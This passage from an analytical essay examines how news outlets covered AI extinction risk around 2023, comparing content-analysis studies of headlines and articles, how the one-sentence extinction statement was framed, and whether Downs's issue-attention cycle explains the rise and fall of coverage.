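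The 7.24 per cent figure covers only articles that reported some harm. Existential risks came up in about 2.8 per cent of all 42,853 articles. The first figure is more useful for studying coverage of AI's harms. The second is more useful for studying AI coverage as a whole, though it may be a little low because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "driverless car", which would bring in articles, such as headset reviews, where extinction would be unlikely to come up.

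Both figures are for a category that covers the collapse of civilisation as well as human extinction. The researchers' examples include people losing control of AI systems in ways that lead to war. Stories about extinction alone must have been somewhat rarer. Articles that mentioned existential risk only in passing also counted, so the number mainly about the subject was probably lower still.

GPT-4o also misclassified some summaries. Two of the researchers tested it by sorting 1,060 summaries by hand, and they put 38 in the existential category. GPT-4o put about 36 of those 38 in the same category, along with about 12 that the researchers had put elsewhere. If its error rates were the same across all the summaries, the true share in the existential category would be closer to 5.7 per cent of the articles reporting harm and 2.2 per cent of all articles.

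This correction rests on only 38 examples, and there is some reason to doubt it. The researchers judged 3.6 per cent of the 1,060 randomly chosen summaries existential, and the model put 3.5 per cent of the whole collection in that category. These shares are so close that the uncorrected figures may be about right.

The GPT-4o instructions that the researchers published also contain a mistake. The definition given for "existential threats" is about unequal access to AI and nearly repeats the definition of ethical risks. If the researchers actually used this wording, the model must have relied on the category's name. Even so, the mistake may have done little harm, because the model found nearly all of the hand-sorted examples.

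A bigger worry is that Allaham and colleagues could not download almost three-quarters of the articles they had links to, because the pages had disappeared or were behind a paywall or a registration form. Subscription newspapers may have written about extinction either more often or less often than free sites.

Shen's study of the *Wall Street Journal*, a subscription newspaper, offers limited evidence of how much coverage concerned extinction. Shen used software to group the paper's AI-risk articles into recurring topics, then matched those topics to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described by researchers and governments. Privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse and socioeconomic harm emerged as active categories, but AI safety failures, the category that would include an AI pursuing its own goals, did not.

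The *Journal* did run some stories of this kind. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists one headlined "How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?" Apparently there were too few of these stories, or they shared too little vocabulary, to form a separate topic.

Attention to extinction varied somewhat with an outlet's politics and region. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, existential risks appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles about AI harms from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. The figure was 9.0 per cent in Europe and 6.7 per cent in North America. In every region, jobs, deception and elections came up far more often.

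### Why another study seems to give a much higher figure

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, used articles from the same database and period but covered only six countries and sorted harms into the seven MIT categories. Of the 12,385 articles that reported harms, "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.1 per cent of the American ones and 18.9 per cent of the British ones, with the other countries ranging from 14.4 per cent in Australia to 21.4 per cent in Israel. These percentages could easily mislead someone looking for a larger figure for extinction coverage.

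The category containing a fifth of the articles covers more than AI escaping human control. It includes AI systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous abilities, but also unreliable programs, programs whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI systems might deserve rights. The researchers noticed that left-leaning American outlets tended to write about failings such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and the end of humanity. Both kinds of story were counted together, so we can't tell from the total what share was about extinction.

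The 7 per cent and 20 per cent figures therefore differ because the researchers defined their categories differently, not because they disagree about the coverage. The two studies also do not strongly confirm each other, since they used the same database over the same months and probably share many articles.

Swedish newspapers offer a more independent check. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish papers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. A researcher classified each piece by whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks included threats to humanity's existence and other hypothetical dangers. The researchers remark in their introduction that much media attention since the pause letter had gone to long-term risks and extinction,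 but they found a growing emphasis on short-term risks in the Swedish opinion pieces from 2022 onwards.

Sweden might have been a likely place to find the opposite, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert. But 74 pieces over more than two decades is a very small sample, and opinion pages depend on who chooses to write for them. The study supports little more than caution about general impressions of what "the media" were saying, including those of researchers.

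If the 2.8 per cent from Allaham and colleagues applied to the 842 articles a month that Ryazanov and colleagues found after ChatGPT's launch, the 18 sites would have published about 23 articles a month that mentioned existential risk, or slightly more than one per site. Each site would have published about 21 articles a month containing a danger frame of some kind. These estimates are rough, because the two samples differ in many ways and 2.8 per cent is an average over almost three years. If the true share in the spring of 2023 was three times as high, which is quite possible, each site would have run about four articles a month that mentioned existential risk.

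### Did the peaks follow products or warnings?

The average in Allaham and colleagues' study covers 34 months, including eleven before ChatGPT's launch and ten after the end of 2023. It could be the same whether existential risk filled a large part of the coverage for a few weeks and then nearly vanished, or was a minor theme throughout. Distinguishing between these patterns requires knowing when the stories appeared.

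Xian and colleagues made weekly counts of news articles that mentioned ChatGPT or another language model, but not of extinction stories. They collected 24,827 English-language articles published between January 2018 and November 2023. Software sorted the articles into 100 clusters by wording, and the researchers assigned each cluster one of ten topics.

Articles about companies developing AI peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, after Google announced Bard on 6 February and Microsoft launched its new version of Bing on 7 February. Articles about regulation and security jumped in the week of 7 May, after the heads of large technology companies met officials at the White House on 4 May.

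The researchers matched these peaks to events by date and suggest the connections only tentatively. The February peak almost certainly followed products, since the coverage was about companies' technology and none of the spring's famous warnings had yet appeared. The May peak is harder to interpret. News of Hinton's departure from Google broke on 1 May, three days before the White House meeting, and a reporter writing about regulation that week could have used either or both as a news peg.

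Xian and colleagues do not include the week of the pause letter or the week of the extinction statement in their examples of peaks in coverage. This is weak evidence that neither event produced the most striking peak in their data, but coverage may well have risen in both weeks.

Their sample also leans towards products. About an eighth of the articles come from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mostly distribute companies' press releases, and only 128 come from the *New York Times*. A company is much more likely to issue a press release about its new chatbot than about extinction risk. The search terms would also have missed any extinction story that did not name a language model. Those that did name one would mostly have fallen under regulation and security, a topic of 4,031 articles that also covered phishing attacks and European law.

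No one seems to have published a monthly count of news stories about AI extinction risk in 2023. A researcher could measure this coverage fairly easily by searching a full-text archive that includes subscription newspapers for words such as "extinction" near "artificial intelligence", reading the results to remove unrelated stories, and dividing each week's total by the number of AI stories that week.

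If the share of AI stories that mentioned extinction stayed level while the total rose, coverage of extinction grew only because coverage of AI did, as seems to have happened with AGI. A jump in that share on 29 March, 1 May and 30 May would mean the warnings were news in their own right. Without a count of these stories, there is fairly good evidence that products drove coverage of AI in general, but only weak evidence that they drove coverage of extinction.

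### What counting leaves out

These studies all count a front-page lead about extinction the same as a technology column that mentions it in the last paragraph. *Time*'s June cover would count as one article, or as none if the researcher's program could not get past the paywall. McCombs and Shaw avoided some of this problem in 1968 by measuring major coverage separately, but the recent studies rely on automatic searches that retrieve an article's text but not its position on the page.

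A claim could take up a small share of coverage and still be hard to miss. It could also be widely reported but given little prominence, which Oliver Darcy thought was happening with the extinction statement. In a media newsletter for CNN (2023) on the day the statement came out, he complained that news organisations had treated it "as just another headline, mixed in with a garden variety of stories". He wrote that some major outlets did not have an article about it on their homepages at all.

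Darcy was reminded of the early days of the Covid pandemic, when newsrooms reported on the spreading virus without conveying how serious it might become. He wondered if people found it hard to accept that something out of a science fiction film could really happen.

Darcy's complaint is useful testimony from someone whose job was to watch other newsrooms, but it doesn't measure how much coverage there was. He did not name the outlets or say how many he had checked. He wrote the same day, before the next morning's newspapers appeared, and homepages change from hour to hour. He also assumed that coverage should match the size of the danger the signatories described, which makes sense only if they were right, or at least might be.

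Others who followed the coverage that spring had the opposite complaint. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told CJR that sensational stories about AI distract the public from "more pressing questions" such as bias, climate impact and newsrooms' dependence on large technology companies. Simon and Darcy disagreed partly about what deserves attention, which counting stories can't settle. But they also seem to have had different impressions of how prominent the alarming stories were. Web archives keep copies of many old homepages, which could help show where the major outlets put the extinction statement on 30 May 2023 and how long it stayed there.

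## Whether the coverage was alarmist

Simon thought stories about AI were too sensational, and Darcy thought they were not nearly worrying enough. Several researchers have tried to settle the question by coding hundreds or thousands of headlines and articles, but they disagree too. Much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things under similar names.

### What would make a story alarmist

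Most people call a story alarmist if it makes a danger seem greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Alarmism about extinction is hard to measure by this definition because experts disagree about the evidence. How many stories a researcher classified as alarmist would depend on their own view of the risk, from all of them for someone who thought it absurd to almost none for someone who agreed with Yudkowsky.

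A narrower and easier test is to compare a story with its source. By this test, a headline is alarmist if it claims more danger than the person or document it reports. If a scientist says that AI could kill everyone, "AI could kill everyone, says scientist" passes and "AI will kill everyone" fails. Coders with opposite opinions about AI should be able to agree on that. The test does not catch faithful reports of exaggerated warnings, and faithful reports could still frighten readers badly. So it helps to use a separate word, "alarming", for stories likely to frighten people, whether or not they exaggerate.

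A story can be negative about AI without being alarming. The headlines that Roe and Perkins (2023) collected in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* include "Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam", from *The Times*. That headline is unflattering to AI but rather comforting to anyone who fears being outwitted by it. A story can also be about risk without being alarming, as a report on a committee's plans for safety testing might be. Some researchers use "hype" only for exaggerated hopes about a technology, while others also use it for exaggerated fears. A finding that newspapers did not hype AI may therefore mean only that they did not exaggerate its benefits.

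### Headlines about danger

Roe and Perkins gathered 671 headlines that appeared in British newspapers between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and contained a term such as "AI" or "ChatGPT". They identified six themes in the headlines and assigned each headline to one, leaving 32 unclassified. The largest theme, "impending danger", comprised 248 strongly worded headlines (37 per cent) about imminent damage, disruption or other severe consequences. Another 26 per cent explained what AI products were or did, 13 per cent described benefits, and 11 per cent described failures and misuse. Roe and Perkins conclude that the press often sensationalised AI.

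This is the best evidence that British headlines were alarming that spring, but much of the alarm was not about extinction. One of Roe and Perkins's three examples of impending danger is the *Daily Mail*'s "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Another, from the *Telegraph*, reports that the head of OpenAI had told American senators about "significant harm". Only the third, from the *Independent*, concerns extinction, and it puts "annihilation" in quotation marks because it is quoting Elon Musk. Roe and Perkins do not say how many of the 248 headlines concerned extinction.

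They call such headlines sensational partly because they think it is inaccurate to describe the risk as the sudden, imminent destruction of society. Many people who worry about extinction would agree that it is not imminent. But a headline reporting that Musk had warned of annihilation gives no timeframe, and it passes the source test. Their collection also ends on the day of the extinction statement, so it misses the next morning's newspapers.

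Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, set out to measure "AI anxiety", the unease a headline conveys when it presents AI as a sort of alien that acts by itself and nobody understands. They treat realistic headlines, rather than cheerful ones, as the opposite of anxious ones. They collected 1,682 headlines from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after, using ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of five countries.

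They then combined nine features of each headline into a single score from 0 to 10. Headlines scored higher if AI was the grammatical subject, if the verb described something people do, or if GPT-4o judged that they portrayed AI as dangerous, dehumanising, uncontrollable or likely to replace people. Question marks, pronouns, words about the future and short, easy wording also raised the score because they are common in clickbait. Names of real people and places lowered it.

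After ChatGPT's launch the average score rose by 10.6 per cent. It fell by 6.8 per cent in the national newspapers but rose by 61.4 per cent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo think regional newsrooms that suddenly took up a fashionable subject were less prepared to cover it well, and their data provide some support for this. The *San Francisco Chronicle* published almost eleven times as many AI headlines as before, and its score rose by half.

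Part of the regional jump, though, probably comes from a change in which newspapers supplied the headlines. The published counts imply that *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten newspapers, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and only about a third afterwards. If the regional figure is an average over all the headlines, it would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style.

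The index is also a doubtful measure of alarm. A headline such as "Can ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" would score points for its question mark, its pronoun and its simple words. The nine features are only loosely correlated, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, where researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Both groups of newspapers began to score lower in March 2023, but an index of alarm about extinction should have risen, since the pause letter and Yudkowsky's op-ed appeared at the end of that month and Hinton's warning followed in May. Sanguinetti and Palomo also measured ordinary positive and negative emotion, and found that negative headlines became more common after the launch but positive ones still outnumbered them.

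*Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) has the largest collection of headlines, about 67,000 from Google News, dated November 2020 to February 2024. Its summary describes an "unreasonable level of emotional negativity", but its results are milder. Human readers marked 1,284 of 12,000 randomly chosen headlines (10.7 per cent) as likely to cause fear, worry, anxiety or concern. They applied the label broadly, even to "OpenAI aiming to create AI as smart as humans, helped by funds from Microsoft". A program that had to classify every headline as either positive or negative classified 60 per cent as positive.

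The researchers anticipate the objection that a tenth is not very much. They compare frightening headlines to a pinch of cyanide, which would make a large bowl of rice deadly. A few frightening headlines might affect readers more than many dull ones, but by that reasoning no share would be low enough to count against the claim, and the data on the 67,000 headlines don't measure how much each one affected readers.

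The word "unreasonable" is even harder to support. The researchers leave separating justified fears from exaggerated ones to future work. They list "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "responsible AI" among the phrases that promote fear, although a company announcing its new responsible AI team would use one of them. They also think AI is no more dangerous in itself than a mathematics textbook, a premise that would make most fear of AI unreasonable regardless of what newspapers print.

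*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, focused on existential risk. A search of British newspapers for the six months after ChatGPT's launch produced 423 articles, of which 196 mentioned existential risk, counting autonomous weapons as part of the subject. Most of the 196 mentioned it only in passing, and the articles ranged from endorsing the idea to criticising it. Horváthová chose five for close reading and concluded that the coverage was marked by "alarmist rhetoric".

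The word "alarmist" fits one of the five articles very well, a *Daily Mail* feature of about 2,000 words. It uses "sinister", "monstrous" and "catastrophic", asks whether people are creating a monster that will enslave them, and ends by suggesting that they abandon AI. But another of the five, a *Guardian* essay headlined "The apocalypse isn't coming", calls talk of extinction silly and a distraction. In *The Times*, two Oxford professors argued that humans were still in control. A piece in the Scottish *Herald* briefly mentions an existential threat before discussing disinformation and the Scottish economy.

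Horváthová picked the five to cover the range of what newspapers were printing, so they help show how a writer builds up alarm but are poor evidence of how often that happens. She also says openly that she opposes discussion of distant and abstract AI futures and began the project after noticing how much of it there was in the news. The more reliable finding is probably that most of the 196 articles brought up existential risk and then moved on to something else.

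### Newspapers that were cautious or cheerful

The studies that people cite on the other side mostly examine optimistic hype. In *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They argue that journalists presented AI as bound to change everyone's lives but left open how, and wrote about governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome, so the newspapers did not simply amplify hype.

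This is fairly good evidence that the three newspapers did not simply promote AI companies, but it is not evidence that their coverage was calm. All three often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, which suggests, if anything, that alarming language was familiar to readers of serious newspapers on three continents. Magalhães does not think journalists did well either, because presenting AI as inevitable suited the companies selling it.

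*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is one of the few studies based on reading whole articles. Three trained coders read 208 articles mainly about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and their judgements generally agreed well. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 per cent of the articles, and drawbacks outweighed benefits in 37 per cent. The *Post* was the most critical and the *Journal* the least. Nine in ten articles were mainly about present uses of AI, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

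The most common complaint about AI was that it did not work very well. Over half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings, and the *New York Times* presented IBM's Watson, which was once supposed to transform medicine, as a lesson in hubris. Articles like these are negative but the opposite of alarmist, so counting all critical stories as alarmist would misclassify them.

The 208 articles date from July 2021 to June 2022. Vicsek and colleagues deliberately chose the year before generative AI took off, and they do not claim to describe later coverage. Their study is most useful as a baseline. Any alarm about extinction in these newspapers in spring 2023 was a departure from their coverage in the year before ChatGPT.

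Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024) that AI coverage as a whole was "anything but dominated by negative angles", though technologists often complain about relentless stories of killer robots. He argued that it tended to follow the industry and take its promises at face value. In British coverage from 2018, nearly 60 per cent of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 published studies had found mostly positive evaluations of AI.

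Nielsen acknowledges that most of this research came before the boom in generative AI, and that Roe and Perkins's early work on British headlines looks rather different. Roe and Perkins cite the same 2018 study, which Nielsen co-wrote, as evidence that the British press dwelt on sensational threats to the world. Both readings could be right if most articles were about products and some of the rest were sensational.

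### Why the results differ

| Study | Material | Dates | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | January to May 2023 | 37% "impending danger" |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries | June 2022 to May 2023 | Anxiety score up 10.6% after ChatGPT |
| *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* | About 67,000 headlines from Google News | November 2020 to February 2024 | 10.7% of a sample of 12,000 likely to cause fear |
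| Horváthová | 196 British articles on existential risk, five of them read closely | November 2022 to May 2023 | "Alarmist rhetoric", but mostly passing mentions |
| University of Manchester | AI coverage in three dailies | June 2020 to September 2023 | Drama and inevitability, not simple hype |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from three American dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | 46% mainly benefits, 37% mainly costs |

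The two 37 per cent figures in the table are unrelated. One is the share of headlines that were about looming danger, and the other is the share of articles in which AI's drawbacks, often its clumsiness, outweighed its benefits.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. The most reassuring evidence, from Vicsek and colleagues and from the older work that Nielsen relied on, predates ChatGPT. After the launch, the share of negative headlines rose in the ten newspapers that Sanguinetti and Palomo studied, and the share of articles with a danger frame rose more modestly in Ryazanov and colleagues' count. All of these results could be right if newspapers were mostly upbeat in 2021 and much more worried by April 2023.

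The choice of articles also affects the findings. Horváthová started with articles that mentioned existential risk, which are much more likely to be alarming than articles about AI in general. Allaham and colleagues found such risks in only about 3 per cent of AI articles, so even if all of those were alarming, AI coverage as a whole would not necessarily be.

Roe and Perkins's figures give little support to the idea that tabloids were alarmist and serious newspapers were not. They classed half of the *Daily Star*'s headlines as impending danger, but *The Times* had the next highest share, at 47 per cent, and the *Daily Mail* had the lowest, at 29 per cent. Their combined counts give 40 per cent for the two tabloids and 36 per cent for *The Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and the *Independent*. With only 75 tabloid headlines, that gap could easily be chance. The *Guardian* and the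 *New York Times* also had two of the three highest scores on the anxiety index.

The difference between newspapers and other sources looks like a more promising explanation. Both studies had people read headlines, yet Roe and Perkins found danger in 37 per cent, while *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* found fear in about 11 per cent. The latter used Google News, which brought in a great deal of material from outside newspapers. The largest single source was *AI Times*, a South Korean trade publication, and PR Newswire, whose press releases seldom try to frighten anyone, was also near the top. The longer period probably lowered the figure as well, because about half of the headlines came from outside 2023.

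Whether coverage appears alarmist can depend on the program used to classify the headlines. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* tested several programs on a sample in which human readers had rated half the headlines as frightening. In the paper's actual collection, only about one headline in nine was frightening, so a program that wrongly flags harmless headlines distorts the results far more there.

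The share of headlines counted as frightening depends heavily on the software, judging by the researchers' published error rates. Out of 1,000 typical headlines, people would mark about 107 as frightening. A ready-made detector of "fear-mongering" would catch 62 of these and wrongly flag about 231 of the other 893, for a total of 29 per cent. A simpler program that the researchers trained on their own readers' labels would flag 25 per cent. Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, would flag 13 per cent, and Mistral, a French one, would flag 9 per cent.

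### One statement under two schemes

None of these researchers coded the headlines and full articles of the same stories separately, which would show how much the choice between them matters. One story that gives some idea is the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, which reported the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, the day it came out.

Under Roe and Perkins's scheme, the coder sees only the headline and has to pick one theme. "Impending danger" is the obvious choice, because the headline is about a severe consequence and is close to their example about Musk and annihilation. The words "could" and "experts warn" make no difference, because the scheme has no milder category for a warning the reporter attributes to someone else.

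A coder using Vicsek and colleagues' scheme reads the whole article and notes the costs and benefits it mentions. The costs include the disaster scenarios the BBC lists from the Center for AI Safety's website, which involve chemical weapons, misinformation, oppressive surveillance and people becoming helplessly dependent on machines. Critics of the statement add bias and inequality. The benefits come from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who mentioned that AI was helping paralysed people to walk and discovering new antibiotics. The article would probably be coded as mainly about costs with some benefits, like 22 per cent of the articles from 2021 and 2022. It would count as free of hype, because the coding sheet uses that word only for grand promises and nobody in the article makes one.

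So the same story is an example of impending danger under one coding scheme and a critical article without hype under the other. Both codings are correct, but neither shows whether the BBC exaggerated. That requires comparing the story with the statement, and by that test the story is alarming but not alarmist. The signatories had written of "the risk of extinction from AI", and the BBC's headline that AI could lead to extinction was about as strong. The BBC also reported in the fourth paragraph that others thought the fears were overblown, and later quoted three people who were sceptical or more worried about nearer harms.

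*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the *New York Times*, kept the signatories' phrase in quotation marks. Its first sentence said the leaders wanted society to treat AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, which goes a little further than the statement's "alongside".

The Independent's *AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn* calls the risks equal, so it fails the test if the source is the statement itself but passes if the source is the Center for AI Safety's press release, whose headline had already equated them. Horváthová, who included this article among the five, faulted it for reinforcing fear with a comparison that came from the Center.

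The next day, the newspaper reran the same opening paragraphs under a new headline, *Humans could be wiped out by robots AI pioneers warn* (2023). Neither the statement, the press release's headline nor the paragraphs themselves mention robots, so here the exaggeration does seem to be the newspaper's own. A researcher who coded only the article's text would have missed it. Sanguinetti and Palomo's software might not have helped much either, because it looked for sentences in which AI or a named model was doing something, and the headline describes robots wiping out humans.

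## Why an old warning became news

Novelty is the simplest of the four explanations, but its main problem is that the warning was old. In August 2015 the *Sunday Times* reported that Stephen Hawking thought full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Editors looking for something new would have had little reason to cover the same warning in 2023.

A story about an old warning can still be new, even though it has no new claim, meaning an argument or finding that nobody had published before. It may involve a new technology, as stories about ChatGPT did. It may quote someone who had never given the warning in public. Or it may report a new event, such as a letter or a resignation, even if every idea in it is familiar.

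### The record before ChatGPT

Nerlich searched Nexis, a database of news articles, on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned more than 2,000 English-language items published since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, well before ChatGPT. About 200 came from British newspapers, starting in October 2007, an average of roughly one a month.

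The 2007 article was about a television series in which the physicist Michio Kaku looked forward to people moulding nature almost as they wished. His guests included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk. In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, helped found a centre at Cambridge to study such risks, which some tabloids nicknamed the centre for Terminator studies. Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the *Independent* in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. By 2015 Elon Musk was calling AI the "biggest existential threat", and in 2016 the *Guardian* quoted Bostrom comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A close reader of British newspapers could have met the extinction statement's main idea several times before 2017.

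Nerlich's search could miss coverage of the extinction statement, because the statement says "extinction" rather than "existential risk". The BBC's story about it was not among her British articles, though this may only be because the BBC is not a newspaper. The search also picked up articles that were not warnings, such as one in the *Sunday Telegraph* in 2022, in which Rees said people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence. Nerlich did not compare her article counts with all AI coverage, so the rise after 2017 may partly reflect growing interest in AI. The survey shows convincingly that the claim was old, but it is only a rough guide to how much attention the claim got.

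### An old claim and a fresh peg

A better version of the novelty explanation is that an old claim becomes news when a new event gives journalists a reason to report it. Each of Nerlich's examples had such an event: a television series in 2007, a new research centre in 2012, the Hollywood film *Transcendence* in 2014, an open letter about autonomous weapons in 2015 and a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in 2020.

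Almost every newspaper article has a peg, so if pegs were available throughout the 2010s, they can't explain by themselves why coverage grew so much in 2023. An open letter isn't enough to explain it either. More than 1,000 scientists, including Hawking, signed one in 2015, although that letter asked for a ban on weapons and did not mainly concern extinction.

In 2023 the news pegs came much faster than before, and people used each one to create the next. The pause letter was a response to the release of GPT-4, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*. Yudkowsky wrote his op-ed in response to the letter, and Doocy quoted the op-ed in a question at the White House. Three weeks later, Krueger (2023) began *Facing AI extinction*, a comment article for *New Scientist*, with the press secretary's laughter and asked why more experts were not speaking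 up.

The other difference was that readers in 2023 could talk to a chatbot themselves, while Hawking and the other scientists in 2014 had a film to point to. Many of these readers had probably never thought about advanced AI before, so an old claim could still be new to them. A passage carried by OODA Loop, a technology and security site, described the whiplash of going in six months from chatbots that write funny sea shanties to AI that could cause human extinction. That shift would hardly have surprised Bostrom, but it might have surprised a general editor.

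People disagreed about whether there was also new evidence. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (*MIT Technology Review*, June 2023) that there was no more evidence for these risks than there had been in 1950. Others took the rapid improvement of chatbots as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, which would make the old argument more urgent without changing its reasoning. Whichever view was right, editors could see that readers had become curious.

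Jenna Burrell, research director of Data & Society, an institute that studies technology's social effects, gave Heaven another reason. She said the chorus of worried voices had become "too loud to be ignored". If she is right, repetition helped the story, at least while new people, most obviously Hinton, kept joining in.

### Writing the extinction statement

The extinction statement is the best test of whether a new event can turn an old claim into news, because little about it was new except its release. The Center for AI Safety published the single sentence on a date it chose, eleven weeks after GPT-4 came out, without a new study or argument.

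Krueger, a machine learning professor, later told a committee of the Canadian parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Hendrycks, the Center's director, had a similar aim. He told Roose that many people in AI expressed such worries only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

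In one sense, the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was more newsworthy than its one-sentence warning. The introduction says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does. Worried researchers who each believe they are alone will keep quiet, and a public list of names can change that even if it changes nobody's opinion.

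Hendrycks and his colleagues kept the statement to 22 words so that people who expected different dangers or wanted different remedies could all sign it. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had refused to sign the pause letter, which demanded a specific remedy, but leaders at all three companies signed the new statement, which asked for no particular law or halt. Roose reported that the draft went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then to the big laboratories, where some employees signed it.

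The word "extinction" made the statement harder to misread. Hendrycks told Heaven that "existential risk" "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people", and the Center wanted to make clear that it was not talking about a damaged economy. He added that many of those involved were also worried about other risks. The statement names the outcome but not how it would happen, which is probably why people with different theories could agree to it.

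This wording was convenient for headline writers. Like Roose's headline, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) and ABC News's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023) quoted the key phrase. DW remarked that the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement, but no headline used the introduction. Zahn's first sentence changed the phrase to "mass extinction", which usually means the loss of a large share of the world's species.

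Some journalists were already tired of such warnings. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) called the statement "yet another warning" in the opening sentence. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that it closely resembled the pause letter from two months earlier. Both outlets still ran the story, so this fatigue affected the tone of their coverage more than the decision to publish. Their readers also follow science and were more likely than most to remember the previous letter.

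In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post published on the day of the release, the Center's staff wrote that they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. A signatory later commented there that ChatGPT had made it acceptable to say AI could be very capable, and that the statement had done the same for existential risk. This is the impression of a sympathetic participant, but it matches the order of events. A product made the subject interesting, and then a signed one-sentence statement gave reporters something to write about.

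### Whether repetition wears a warning out

If novelty brought the warning into the news, later versions of it should have attracted less and less interest. The best-known theory of how interest fades is in *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), an article about Americans' sudden concern for the environment. Downs thought public attention to a problem depends less on how bad the problem is than on a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

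In the first stage, experts or interest groups may be alarmed but the public is not. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people become very confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement. Interest declines in the fourth stage because some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually reached its own second stage. In the long fifth stage, interest is below its peak but occasionally revives, and on average it stays higher than before the cycle began.

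The years up to June 2023 look a lot like the first two stages. Downs also listed conditions that make a problem likely to go through the whole cycle, and AI extinction risk meets them only in part. It meets the condition that powerful people benefit from the source of the problem, as they did from cars and cheap energy. Downs's first condition is that most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. Extinction would affect everyone but has hurt nobody so far, so people have even fewer daily reminders of it than of poverty or bad public transport. His last condition is that the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. The end of humanity is an exciting subject, but television cannot show it every night as it once showed riots.

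The theory is hard to refute because it accounts for both a decline (the fourth stage) and a revival (the fifth). Meadows (1995), an environmental writer, described a similar cycle in journalism, in which reporters discover something "new", make too much of it and then turn to the doubters. Meadows was sure that the environment would be "hot again" but gave no date, so the forecast was bound to look right eventually.

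Downs's prediction that attention will settle above its old level is easier to test. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs had relied on his own perception rather than measurements. They collected 2,071 cases in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak decade, such as defence and welfare, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. This supports Downs, but the data cover government agencies, which keep their staff and budgets when the public loses interest. The pattern may not hold for newspapers, because they can drop a subject overnight.

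Nisbet (2006) explained such waves of press coverage by how hard interested groups lobby journalists, whether the subject gives reporters a developing story, and what other issues are competing for space. This explanation does not rely on boredom, so repeating a warning would matter less to coverage than having nothing new to report.

### Coverage after 2023

On 13 April 2024, The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that OpenAI, the best-known AI company, had "largely faded" from the television channels the project monitors. The posts just before and after it on the project's blog were about TikTok and squatting, which were both getting a lot of airtime. This fits Downs's idea that new issues push out old ones, but how often channels mention OpenAI is a poor measure of their interest in extinction risk.

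*A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 news articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the chatbot's launch. Coverage driven by novelty gave way to steadier attention, with a strong emphasis on education, jobs and governance. This suggests the decline on television was part of a wider settling of news coverage, though the study was about ChatGPT, not warnings.

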